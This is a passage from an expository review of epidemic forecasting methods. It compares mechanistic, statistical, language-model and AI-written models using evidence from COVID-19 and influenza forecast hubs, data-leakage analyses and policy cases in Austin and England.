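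Jafari, Fox and colleagues studied retraining more directly in their 2026 paper, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, using about 20 years of weekly data on flu-like illness from ten US regions. They retrained a neural network called PatchTST on all the data so far, either every 200 weeks or every 10 weeks. Retraining every 10 weeks reduced the average squared error over horizons of one to four weeks by only 4%, from 0.439 to 0.422.

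Seasonal flu is a mild test of updating, because each winter resembles earlier ones and the latest values already show where the season stands. The result provides little evidence about a new disease or a first lockdown, but it suggests that in ordinary seasons models adapt mostly through new inputs rather than new weights.

### Pretrained models

Pretraining means training a model on large collections of other data before applying it to the disease in question. Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five pretrained models on diseases including influenza, chickenpox and dengue, and found strong short-term accuracy (*Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*). Jafari and colleagues compared pretrained models with other models on the flu data. The table shows some of the squared errors from that comparison.

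| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| Chronos (best version), which treats numbers like words | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on road traffic | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| MultiFoundationCore, a combination of pretrained models | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

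One week ahead, ARIMA was nearly as good as the neural networks. Four weeks ahead, it was barely better than the historical average. ARIMA and Chronos forecast one step at a time and use each forecast as input for the next, so their errors accumulate. PatchTST and MultiFoundationCore forecast all four weeks at once.

A model's pretraining data may include the outcomes it is later asked to forecast, a problem called leakage. The flu admissions in the table cover only about the last three seasons, and Jafari and colleagues tested their models on the most recent part of the flu record. Unless they removed the test weeks from the admissions data, the models were pretrained on the same winters they later had to forecast. Leakage cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because more than half of it came from road traffic data, which contain no information about the size of a flu season.

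Pretraining on simulated epidemics avoids the problem because simulations contain no real outcomes. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) takes this approach and tests its model on 17 diseases from historical American records.

Jafari and colleagues took more care than most to avoid another form of leakage, giving each model the data as published on the forecast date, without later corrections. But their main comparison included neither a last-value baseline nor a compartmental model. The baseline matters because, in Lyu and colleagues' tests on similar flu data, every method did worse than the baseline one week ahead, and only some did slightly better four weeks ahead.

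### Language models and new variants

A new variant, like a change in behaviour, changes β. It tends to appear in laboratory reports before it affects hospital admissions, so it is a good test of whether a model can use text to anticipate a change.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, built PandemicLLM from Meta's language model LLaMA 2. For each US state and week, they wrote a prompt of about 300 words on the state's population, health system, vaccination rate, policies, recent hospital admissions and circulating variants. They trained the model to choose one of five trends in COVID-19 admissions, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase".

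Training used data from January 2021 to September 2022, and the test covered the following 16 weeks. The largest version chose the right trend in 57% of forecasts one week ahead and 49% three weeks ahead. The best comparison model was right in 47% and 38%. None of the comparison models was compartmental or received any text.

Admissions fell in September 2022 and rose from November as the BQ.1 variant spread, so the test included a turning point. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its first report on BQ.1 on 27 October, and Du and colleagues added the information to the prompts that week without retraining the model. This reduced the mid-sized version's error on three-week forecasts by 28%. The result is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can respond to new information, but it comes from a single variant. The 50 states are also not independent tests,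 because admissions rose in most of them at about the same time.

Du and colleagues did not separately test how the model responds to policy changes, and most American restrictions had ended by late 2022. Leakage is unlikely to explain much of the result, since Meta says LLaMA 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022.

The peer-reviewed version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports a test covering 19 months. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), Du and colleagues trained three versions of their model on progressively more data, then tested them over long periods without retraining.

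In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a PandemicLLM-style model on data up to May 2021 and tested it on the next 81 weeks, which included five periods dominated by different variants. They compared a model with fixed weights, one trained further as outcomes arrived, and their own system, EpiEvolve, which keeps the weights fixed but adds information about earlier forecasts to the prompt.

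EpiEvolve works in a weekly cycle:

1. The model forecasts the trend in each state.
2. When the outcomes arrive, it writes a one-sentence note on each forecast, including what should have changed it if it was wrong.
3. Every four weeks, or when a new variant appears or errors jump, the system turns recurring notes into rules.
4. The next prompt includes eight similar past cases and any rules that match the current situation.

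One rule was to predict a moderate increase when a new variant was emerging, admissions had been stable for at least two of the last five weeks and less than 75% of people were vaccinated. In June 2022, this rule helped the model correctly forecast a rise in Florida. Without the notes and rules, the same model forecast no change.

| Model | Right trend, all periods | BA.5 variant | BQ.1 variant | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
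|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 56% | 43% | 46% | 5 |
| Further training | 57% | 46% | 49% | 5 |
| Fixed weights and similar past cases | 59% | 49% | 51% | 4 |
| EpiEvolve | 63% | 56% | 58% | 2 |
| US forecast hub ensemble, converted to trends | 33% | 14% | 17% | – |

The model with fixed weights was right 71% of the time during the first Omicron wave, before BA.5. Training it further as new data arrived barely helped, and it took just as long to recover. This may be because each week adds only 50 examples, one per state. Changing the prompt worked better than changing the weights, but even EpiEvolve forecast poorly for about two weeks after each new variant.

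The recovery times need some caution because Lu and colleagues measured how long each model took to return to its own usual accuracy in the new period. A model that remains inaccurate can therefore appear to recover. Lu and colleagues also report EpiEvolve's main results using the settings that scored highest on the test weeks. With 12 past cases in the prompt instead of eight, its accuracy fell to about 62%, still well above 56%.

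The comparison with the hub ensemble is much weaker. Random guessing among five possible trends would be right about 20% of the time, and the ensemble did worse than that in the last two periods. The hub's teams had forecast numbers of admissions, and Lu and colleagues converted each forecast range into a single trend. The low scores may reflect this conversion more than the quality of the original forecasts.

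Leakage is also a concern, because the language model, Qwen3, came out in 2025 and the test covered 2021 and 2022. Lu and colleagues kept future data out of the prompts, but they could not remove what the model might have learned about those years in pretraining. This affects the comparison with the hub ensemble more than the comparison between versions, which all used the same language model.

### AI-written forecasting code and revised data

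AI systems can also write forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called ERA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. ERA can write models with transmission equations as well as purely data-driven ones.

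Aygün and colleagues used ERA to forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program that scored best on the previous six weeks, so the whole model could change during the season. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub ensemble.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced this advantage to revisions in the data. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the numbers available on a forecast date often differ from the final ones. The hub's teams forecast from the first reports, while ERA's programs used the corrected series.

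The difference between first reports and final data is largest for the most recent weeks, which matter most to a forecast. Suppose admissions over three weeks were really 100, 120 and 144, but were first reported as 100, 118 and 108. A model using the first reports would estimate that the epidemic had started to decline, while a model using the final data would forecast further growth. In real time, a forecaster cannot easily tell late reports from a real drop caused by people staying at home.

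Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent data point later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means ERA did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest data point | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data hardly changed, ERA and the ensemble were equally good. The nine state-week combinations with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's overall advantage. ERA's average WIS in those nine was 88, compared with 189 for the ensemble. ERA's 8% gain in the group with revisions of 1–5% is harder to explain by such small revisions, although earlier data points may also have changed. Even if ERA only matched the ensemble, that would be a good result for a program that no forecasting team wrote.

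Aygün and colleagues also gave ERA short descriptions of eight models from hub teams and asked it to write its own versions. Six of ERA's eight versions scored better than the originals, but the originals were real-time submissions, so this comparison probably has the same flaw.

The same problem can affect any test on past epidemics that compares new models with archived hub forecasts. It is less serious when all the models use the same corrected data, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But such tests still make forecasting look easier than it is, particularly around turning points, when late reports can hide a change in transmission or look like one.

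Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* by submitting forecasts in real time during the 2025/26 American season. Their ensemble of several AI-written models matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in babies and older people. Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their own findings, because the method had changed substantially and rankings vary from season to season.

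Lyu and colleagues found something similar with another AI system that writes forecasting code. They let it improve a model for 24 hours using only flu data from before the pandemic, then tested the model on all 11 of their datasets. The model beat the last-value baseline on six of them, including four where none of the existing networks that use data from neighbouring regions had beaten the simpler methods.

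## Forecasts submitted in real time

A team that submits its forecast before anyone knows the outcome cannot benefit from hindsight or from health agencies' later corrections to the data. Forecast hubs enforce early submission with weekly deadlines. In the German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub, teams used data up to each Monday and uploaded their forecasts to a public repository by Tuesday afternoon. Each forecast gave weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, as a central estimate and 23 quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 5% quantile, for example, 5% of the time. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first ten weeks in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, using scoring rules they had published four days before the first forecasts arrived.

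Forecasters working in real time face problems that tests on past data leave out. On 24 November 2020, for example, the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to their records. Only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for this in their forecasts.

Because every team uses the same format, researchers can also score many models on the same weeks and places to see whether one type does better than another. But the teams chose their own methods, so a difference between types may instead come from differences between the teams.

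### Sixty-one models of American deaths

The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Rahmandad and colleagues analysed 490,210 of its forecasts of weekly deaths, which 61 models produced between 13 April 2020 and 29 March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 locations, including the whole country, and extended 1 to 20 weeks ahead, although about half of the models forecast no more than four weeks ahead.

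The researchers measured the error of each central estimate per head of population. A plain average of these errors would favour teams that skipped difficult states or weeks, so the researchers used a regression that gave each combination of location, date and horizon its own level of difficulty and therefore compared models only on the same targets.

About half of the groups on the hub used compartmental models, 38% used data-driven ones such as fitted curves, regressions and machine learning, and about 12% used ensembles. Up to four or five weeks ahead, the data-driven models and ensembles were more accurate than compartmental models without state resetting. At longer horizons, they were less accurate. Compartmental models with state resetting were the most accurate on average at both short and long horizons, and their advantage over the last-value baseline and the other types was statistically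 significant.

The delay between infection and death probably explains much of this pattern. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two or three weeks have already caught it, so a regression on recent cases and deaths can forecast those deaths well. A compartmental model that has run for months without correction may start its forecast from the wrong number of infections. Most deaths two months ahead will come from infections that have not yet happened, and recent trends contain little information about those.

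The result for state resetting comes from very few teams. Only 9% of the models used it, or six or seven if that share refers to all of the 70 or so groups on the hub. Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that resetting may partly reflect more sophisticated modelling in general. They also found large differences in accuracy among models of the same type.

The researchers then looked at how the more accurate compartmental models set future transmission. Several used policy and mobility data to estimate past transmission, then assumed that current restrictions would continue, that the weather would change transmission, or that the reproduction number would drift back towards 1. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) model switched restrictions on and off in its main forecast when daily deaths crossed 8 per million people, or 80 a day in a state of 10 million. This model was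 the only one in the hub in which the researchers could confirm that the epidemic itself changed behaviour.

### A simple model with its parts removed

Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model, SEIRb, to test which features matter. It has only the four SEIR compartments for each American state, and no vaccines, variants, age groups or mobility data. Transmission varies with the weather and falls as people perceive a higher risk of death, under the rule described in the section on mathematics. Just before each forecast, the researchers reset the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent deaths and cases.

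They refitted the model on 46 dates between May 2020 and March 2021 for 53 locations, each time forecasting deaths for the next 20 weeks. They then repeated this with one feature missing. The benchmark was the median of the hub's 61 models and the SEIRb versions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SEIRb | Better than the median ensemble; second-best individual model beyond five weeks |
| Without feedback | Much worse than the ensemble and most individual models |
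| Without state resetting | Worse at short horizons, but about the same beyond eight weeks |
| Without weather | Worse, especially at long horizons |

All versions with feedback beat the ensemble at longer horizons. At short horizons, the full model ranked among the ten best but behind several hub models, including a mechanistic one from the University of Massachusetts.

Feedback may explain why resetting stopped mattering after eight weeks. In a model with a constant β and few immune people, a forecast that starts with 30% too many infections stays 30% too high at every horizon. With feedback, the extra infections lead to extra deaths, which make the simulated public more cautious, and that caution brings infections back down. The forecast therefore depends less and less on its starting point.

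The result for feedback is strong but narrow, because SEIRb without feedback has a single transmission rate for the whole record, apart from the effect of weather. The experiment shows that feedback beats a constant β fitted to as much as a year of data, but not that it beats a β fitted to recent weeks or a semi-mechanistic model that holds Rt at its latest value.

SEIRb's forecasts were not made in real time either. The researchers designed the model already knowing how the first year of the pandemic had gone, and they accept that hindsight probably helped. If they fitted it to the death counts as they stood in May 2021, it also had the benefit of corrected data, an advantage Bracher and Funk also found in the AI-written forecasts. However, two models that did forecast in real time were among the best at long horizons. These were IHME's model and YYG-ParamSearch, a compartmental model with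 state resetting. They are better evidence that a mechanistic model can make good forecasts more than a month ahead.

The best models beat the last-value baseline at all horizons up to 20 weeks, but their lead stopped growing after 12 weeks.

### Forty-seven European models

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* describes the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021. In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025) evaluated 181,851 of these forecasts from 47 models over two years. They grouped the models by type (agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other) and by whether a team forecast for one place or several.

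They scored case and death forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS) after taking logarithms of both forecasts and outcomes. On this scale, a forecast of 200 deaths when 100 occur is penalised as much as a forecast of 2,000 when 1,000 occur. Without the logarithms, large countries and large waves would dominate the average.

The raw average scores differed between types of model, but teams had forecast different countries and weeks, some much harder than others. Suppose a typical score is 0.2 in calm weeks and 0.6 during a wave. A team that forecasts only calm weeks averages 0.2, while an equally skilled team that forecasts both equally often averages 0.4 and looks twice as bad.

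Sherratt and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that, in outline, splits each score into parts:

score = model type + one or several places + horizon + state of the epidemic + country and date + individual model + unexplained remainder

The terms for horizon, country, date and the state of the epidemic account for how hard each target was. The term for the individual model keeps one very good or very bad team from determining the result for its whole type. Suppose three statistical models have average scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, where lower is better, and three mechanistic ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The statistical models do better on average, 0.4 against 0.5, but scores within each type vary much more than the two averages differ. Thousands more forecasts from the same six models would not help show which type is better, because they would only measure each model's average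 more precisely.

After the adjustment, there was little systematic difference between the model types. Models built for a single place did somewhat better than those covering several, but the evidence for this was weak. Much of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained.

Drafts of the study show how easily such results can shift. An early version on deaths alone, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, found that mechanistic models varied the most, with some beating the ensemble and others scoring up to three times worse. In a sensitivity analysis without the term for individual models, the p-value for the advantage of single-country models was 0.02, but it rose to 0.39 when the researchers also left out forecasts around anomalous data. Sherratt and colleagues added cases in the next draft, where statistical models did slightly better on deaths, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped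 widely.

The American and European studies seem to disagree about whether the type of model matters, but they asked different questions.

| | Rahmandad and colleagues | Sherratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | US states and territories | 32 European countries |
| Period | April 2020 to March 2021 | March 2021 to March 2023 |
| Outcome | Deaths | Cases and deaths |
| Horizon | 1–20 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
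| Measure | Error of the central estimate per head | WIS on a logarithmic scale |
| Compartmental models split by state resetting | Yes | No |

The forecast horizon matters most. In the American data, compartmental models overtook data-driven ones only after four or five weeks. The European forecasts end there, so they cannot show whether compartmental models have the same advantage at longer range. In Gozzi and colleagues' refitted epidemics, mobility-driven and feedback models performed about equally well over four weeks, which also suggests that differences in model structure matter little at that range.

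The two studies overlap at short horizons, where the American data-driven models beat compartmental models without state resetting. Sherratt and colleagues combined mechanistic models with and without resetting, which could hide a similar gap. By March 2021, teams also had a year of experience, and vaccines and variants had begun to influence transmission as much as behaviour did. Both studies adjusted for the difficulty of the targets, so difficulty alone cannot explain the different results. Neither study sorted its models by their assumptions about future behaviour.

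### Turning points in Germany and Poland

Averages over many weeks can hide how a model performs when transmission changes. The German and Polish hub covered several abrupt changes, and its organisers published results for each model. The table shows each model's average WIS for case forecasts two weeks ahead. Scores are comparable only within a column, and a dash means the model did not cover that country.

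| Forecast | Germany, Oct–Dec 2020 | Poland, Oct–Dec 2020 | Germany, Jan–Apr 2021 | Poland, Jan–Apr 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value baseline | 25,543 | 35,107 | 17,330 | 22,709 |
| Latest growth rate continues | 26,195 | 34,212 | 14,679 | 22,165 |
| EpiNow2 (semi-mechanistic, future Rt held constant) | 27,293 | 25,308 | 21,478 | 22,098 |
| Epi1Ger (compartmental) | 21,058 | – | 16,621 | – |
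| MOCOS-agent1 (agent-based) | – | 24,976 | – | 11,380 |
| EpiExpert (human judgement) | 22,157 | 24,980 | 13,607 | 17,408 |
| Median ensemble | 25,017 | 24,620 | 12,734 | 16,241 |

Cases in Germany levelled off in early November 2020, just after the country brought in a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. Many teams had relied on their models to pick up new trends from the data. Numerous models and the ensemble forecast continued growth for the first half of the month. Over the period, the ensemble performed barely better than the last-value baseline in Germany, partly because cases there were flat about half the time.

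Epi1Ger and EpiNow2 do not represent government measures such as the lockdown, yet both adjusted to the flatter curve faster than most models. EpiNow2 still did not beat the baseline over the whole period. Bracher and colleagues found no clear advantage for any type of model, although those that extended recent growth rates overshot more after a change in trend.

EpiExpert averages predictions that experts and non-experts enter on a website. Its forecasts were among the better ones in both countries and did well just after the trend changed, perhaps because people can take a new lockdown into account before it affects case counts.

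*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covers January to April 2021, when restrictions were strict but fairly stable. This time most models beat the last-value baseline. Cases rose or fell steadily for weeks at a time, which made forecasting easier but also meant that many models did little better than a simple extension of the latest growth rate.

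Two turning points in those months had different causes. German cases fell until late February and then rose because the more transmissible Alpha variant was replacing the original virus. A made-up example shows why forecasters miss this kind of turn. Suppose 9,000 weekly cases come from the old variant, which shrinks by 20% a week, and 1,000 come from the new one, which grows by 20% a week. Total cases fall for six weeks, from 10,000 to about 5,300, and then rise. A forecaster who sees only the totals in week 4 and extends the latest trend expects about 3,900 cases in week 8, but there will be about 5,800.

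Nobody's behaviour changes in this example, and each variant's growth rate stays constant. A compartmental model with two variants and fixed parameters would forecast the turn correctly if the forecaster knew both growth rates. A data-driven model could do the same with data on each variant. Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany included Alpha, both from 1 March, when cases had already begun to rise. One of their models, Karlen-pypm, then went from giving the lowest forecast to giving the highest. Sequencing data had been scarce, so the share of Alpha was uncertain.

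In Poland, cases peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. Most models, and the ensemble, forecast that cases would keep rising, but two agent-based models from Polish teams, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, forecast the downturn. The teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March, and estimated the effect from earlier Polish restrictions. They also allowed for seasonal effects. Their forecasts depended as much on knowledge of Polish politics as on the structure of the models. This is one of the few real-time examples of forecasters predicting a change in transmission before it appeared in the data.

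However, performance at a single turning point can be misleading. ICM-agentModel's average score one week ahead was more than three times as bad as the ensemble's, partly because a team that missed a week was given the worst score of any model for that week. Only ITWW-county_repro forecast Germany's February upturn two weeks in advance. It extends recent growth in each county, so it may have picked up early increases in a few regions. But earlier in the decline it had also forecast upturns that did not happen, and its score for German cases two weeks ahead was 25,851, much worse than the baseline's 17,330.

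Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If evaluators look only at dramatic events, the model that predicts drama every week will look best.

### Why deaths are easier to forecast than cases

Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a downturn in cases gives early warning of a downturn in deaths. Case forecasts have no equally good early signal. In Germany in autumn 2020, the median ensemble's average WIS for deaths two weeks ahead was 216, compared with 510 for the last-value baseline. For cases, the ensemble and the baseline scored almost the same. The gap for deaths is partly due to their steady rise, since extending the latest growth in deaths scored 246.

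The link between cases and deaths can also change. German cases were flat overall in late November and early December 2020, and several models forecast that deaths would level off too. But cases were still rising among the oldest people, who face the highest risk of dying, and deaths kept increasing. Most of the models had no age groups and underpredicted deaths.

The same difference between cases and deaths appears in the United States. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. At the state level, only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the last-value baseline over 17 months. In the companion paper, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), most death forecasts beat that baseline.

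Case forecasts were least accurate when they were most needed. Lopez and colleagues used the estimated Rt in each state to classify weeks as increasing, peak, decreasing or lowest point. Teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. For peak weeks, they most often forecast an increase. As the winter wave of 2020 began, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the states' case counts, even one week ahead. The ensemble's last published forecasts, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the whole period because they failed to predict how fast Omicron would spread. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month.

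In theory, any model that holds transmission at its recent level while the true rate drifts will make these errors, even if it is updated weekly. Part of the pattern also comes from sorting the weeks in hindsight, as in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

Only three of the 26 models assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. One of them, CU-select, was among the six forecasts that beat the baseline at both state and national level. The other five included the hub's ensemble, a compartmental model, a growth-rate model and LNQ-ens1, which combined machine-learning models. Three models are too few to show whether the assumption helped, and Lopez and colleagues did not have detailed enough descriptions of the methods to explain why any model did well.

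According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), three studies compared human forecasts of respiratory infections with models. One of them, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, used the hub described above. In all three, people tended to forecast cases better than the models did, but in the two COVID-19 studies the ensemble of models forecast deaths better than people did. This is consistent with the expectation that people help most where models lack an early signal. Deaths are easier to model because they depend mainly on infections that have already occurred, whereas future cases depend on decisions that people may read about in the news.

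### Seasonal influenza

Seasonal flu differs because people's behaviour varies less from one winter to the next. Schools close at about the same dates each year, and few people change their contacts because of flu. Past epidemic curves already include the effects of holidays and normal winter habits, so a statistical model can learn them without representing behaviour.

Before COVID-19, statistical models did slightly better than mechanistic ones in three multi-model studies of real-time forecasts cited by Bracher and colleagues, two on seasonal flu and one on dengue. They expect a new disease to differ because it comes with little historical data and more changes in reporting and restrictions, which may favour mechanistic models. They found no such advantage in their own COVID-19 forecasts, but these covered only ten weeks.

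The CDC has run its flu forecasting project, FluSight, since the 2010/11 season. It now combines weekly forecasts from about 30 academic and industry teams into an ensemble (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*). In the 2024/25 season, teams forecast hospital admissions one, two and three weeks ahead for the US as a whole, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (2026) reports that 38 models had enough forecasts for the CDC to evaluate.

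One of these models, Influpaint, is purely data-driven and improved over several seasons. It generates possible epidemic curves by filling in future weeks the way image generators fill in the missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes its record in FluSight. In 2022/23 it ranked ninth of 17 models, and its 50% ranges contained only 36% of the outcomes. The weeks it generated did not join up with the weeks already observed. A compartmental model that starts from the wrong number of infections has much the same fault, which state resetting corrects. After its developers changed the algorithm and the training data, Influpaint was among the top models in 2024/25.

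The AI-written models that matched or beat the CDC's hub ensembles in 2025/26 also made their forecasts under fairly steady conditions, because by then COVID-19 was returning each year without lockdowns. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well they would forecast a new pandemic in which people suddenly stay at home.

Transmission models can also work for flu if forecasters correct them often enough. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* (2026) tested such models on ten years of European data on flu-like illness, forecasting one to four weeks ahead. Models that linked countries gave better forecasts than models that treated each country separately, both in ordinary weeks and around the start and peak of waves. The test used past data, so it does not show how the models would have done with incomplete reports.

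FluSight forecasts extend only three weeks ahead, so they don't cover the longer horizons at which Rahmandad and colleagues found that compartmental models did better at forecasting COVID-19 deaths.

### What hub comparisons can and cannot separate

These studies classify models crudely. A "mechanistic" model may hold β constant for months, refit it weekly, or change it when deaths cross a threshold. A "statistical" model may use only past deaths or add data on mobility and policy. If two models in the same category make opposite assumptions about behaviour, averaging over the category gives little information about either assumption.

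A model on a forecast hub can also keep its name while its method changes from one month to the next. IHME's model began as a fitted curve and became mechanistic early in the pandemic. Rahmandad and colleagues classified models that changed by their most recent documented method, so some early forecasts may be in the wrong category.

Combining different types of model might still help if their errors cancelled out. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined forecasts*, using European hub forecasts for five countries between March 2021 and March 2022. They built every possible ensemble from the models with enough submissions and compared single-type ensembles with mixed ones. Mixed ensembles were not clearly better. Adding models helped most up to about four models, whatever their type.

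One explanation is that models of different types make the same mistake at the same time. If a compartmental model and a regression both assume that recent transmission will continue, both will miss the same peak, and so will their average. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation, and few ensembles in their data contained only one type of model.

Teams submit forecasts voluntarily, and some stop. LNQ-ens1, the most accurate model of US cases, stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its average score excludes some of the weeks that were hardest to forecast. Adjusting for difficulty helps, but it cannot show how accurate the model would have been during Delta. In the European data on deaths, models that had recently forecast poorly were slightly more likely to drop out the following week, so the models that remain for comparison may be better than those a health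 agency had to choose from at the time.

Millions of forecasts can also provide only a few independent tests. American states had their waves at similar times, so a model that happened to get the autumn 2020 peak right scored well in dozens of states and at many horizons. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that this success may be luck. The 9.7 million US case forecasts cover only four surges: late summer 2020, the following winter, Delta and the start of Omicron.

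## Forecasts that guided policy

Modellers and their critics have re-examined several forecasts that governments acted on. Each case covers one place and a few waves, so it is a weaker test than a forecast hub. But these forecasts reached officials and the public, who could react to them.

### Austin: a transmission rate that changed every day

From spring 2020, a University of Texas team forecast COVID-19 hospital patients for the city of Austin. The forecasts influenced the city's alert levels and the opening of an overflow hospital in a convention center. Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, describe the model, which is an SEIR model with age and risk groups. Its transmission rate was not constant:

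β(t) = β(0) × exp[b₁(t)M₁(t) + b₂(t)M₂(t) + Z(t)]

M₁ and M₂ summarise eight kinds of mobile-phone data, such as time at home and visits to bars. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly movement affects transmission, and they can drift daily, for instance as people start wearing masks. Z covers changes that movement does not explain. The team kept re-estimating all of these from hospital data.

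Over the forecast period, b₁, b₂ and Z varied at random. This widened the forecast ranges, but nothing in the model made people more careful as hospitals filled. The model also shrank Z towards zero by 3% a day. If people's caution had brought Z to −0.5, transmission would be at 61% of the level their movements implied. Twenty days later, the central forecast would put it at 76%. This may have added to overprediction, depending on how much of people's caution the model attributed to Z.

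*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts made on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022 with what happened 1 to 20 days later. The forecasts for hospital and intensive care patients were typically too high, especially at longer horizons. The bias was weaker for deaths.

They then compared dates when the outcome had been rising over the previous 14 days with dates when it had been falling. In all 12 regressions, one for each combination of three outcomes and four horizons, errors were higher on dates when the outcome had been rising. In one regression for hospital patients, the gap was 126 patients. This classification uses only data from before the forecast date, so the team could in principle have spotted and corrected the bias at the time.

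The regressions probably overstate the precision of the estimated gap. The 246 dates cover only the winter surge of 2020–21 and the Delta and Omicron waves, and they are about two and a half days apart, so the 20-day forecasts overlap heavily.

Sudhakar and colleagues blame the SIR framework, chiefly its assumptions that people mix at random, that nobody enters or leaves the population, and that infection has no latent period or only a crudely modelled one. They extend their conclusion to all compartmental models, but tested no other kind of model and no altered version of this one. The Texas model also had an exposed state and a changing transmission rate. They also suggest that the mobility summaries misrepresented how people moved, which would be a fault in the data, not the equations. Their description of the model includes a regression on daily death rates, which does not match the model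 that Fox and colleagues document.

The modellers' own evaluation covers the period up to February 2021. Their 95% ranges contained 92.9% of hospital patient counts one week ahead and 87.9% three weeks ahead. They compared the model with a random walk, an ARIMA model and a version without mobility data, and all four had similar errors in their central forecasts. If the transmission equations were the main problem, the random walk and ARIMA models should have been clearly more accurate. Those two models were accurate in calm periods but missed rapid growth and decline, when the full model did best.

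Removing the mobility data widened the forecast ranges, so they contained more of the outcomes but were less useful for planning. Reich and Ray (2022), in *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, warn against drawing broad conclusions from this result, since another model might handle uncertainty well without mobility data. They direct the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which the Texas team contributed.

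Fox and colleagues also found that their model overpredicted, with the largest errors around the peaks of July 2020 and January 2021, shortly after the city moved to its strictest alert level. They suggest that the model missed a feedback. As patient numbers rose, city leaders tightened the rules and publicised the pessimistic forecasts to encourage caution. The response could affect the model's forecasts only through later mobility and hospital data, and people typically enter hospital 11 or 12 days after infection.

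A constant β therefore cannot explain the error, but the assumption that there would be no response to the epidemic might. The city had published the admission levels that would trigger each alert stage, so a model could have simulated at least the official part of the response. This explanation is less certain for January 2021, because cases fell quickly in many American places at about that time, for reasons that Reich and Ray say remain unclear.

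### England's Omicron wave

In December 2021, Omicron cases in the UK were doubling about every two days. SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reports to the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), set out three scenarios for England in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021).

| Scenario | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
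| Existing "Plan B" measures | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Return to Step 2 of the spring 2021 reopening | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Return to Step 1, which was stricter | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

The government kept Plan B. The seven-day average of deaths peaked at 202 a day, a third of the lowest figure projected for that scenario.

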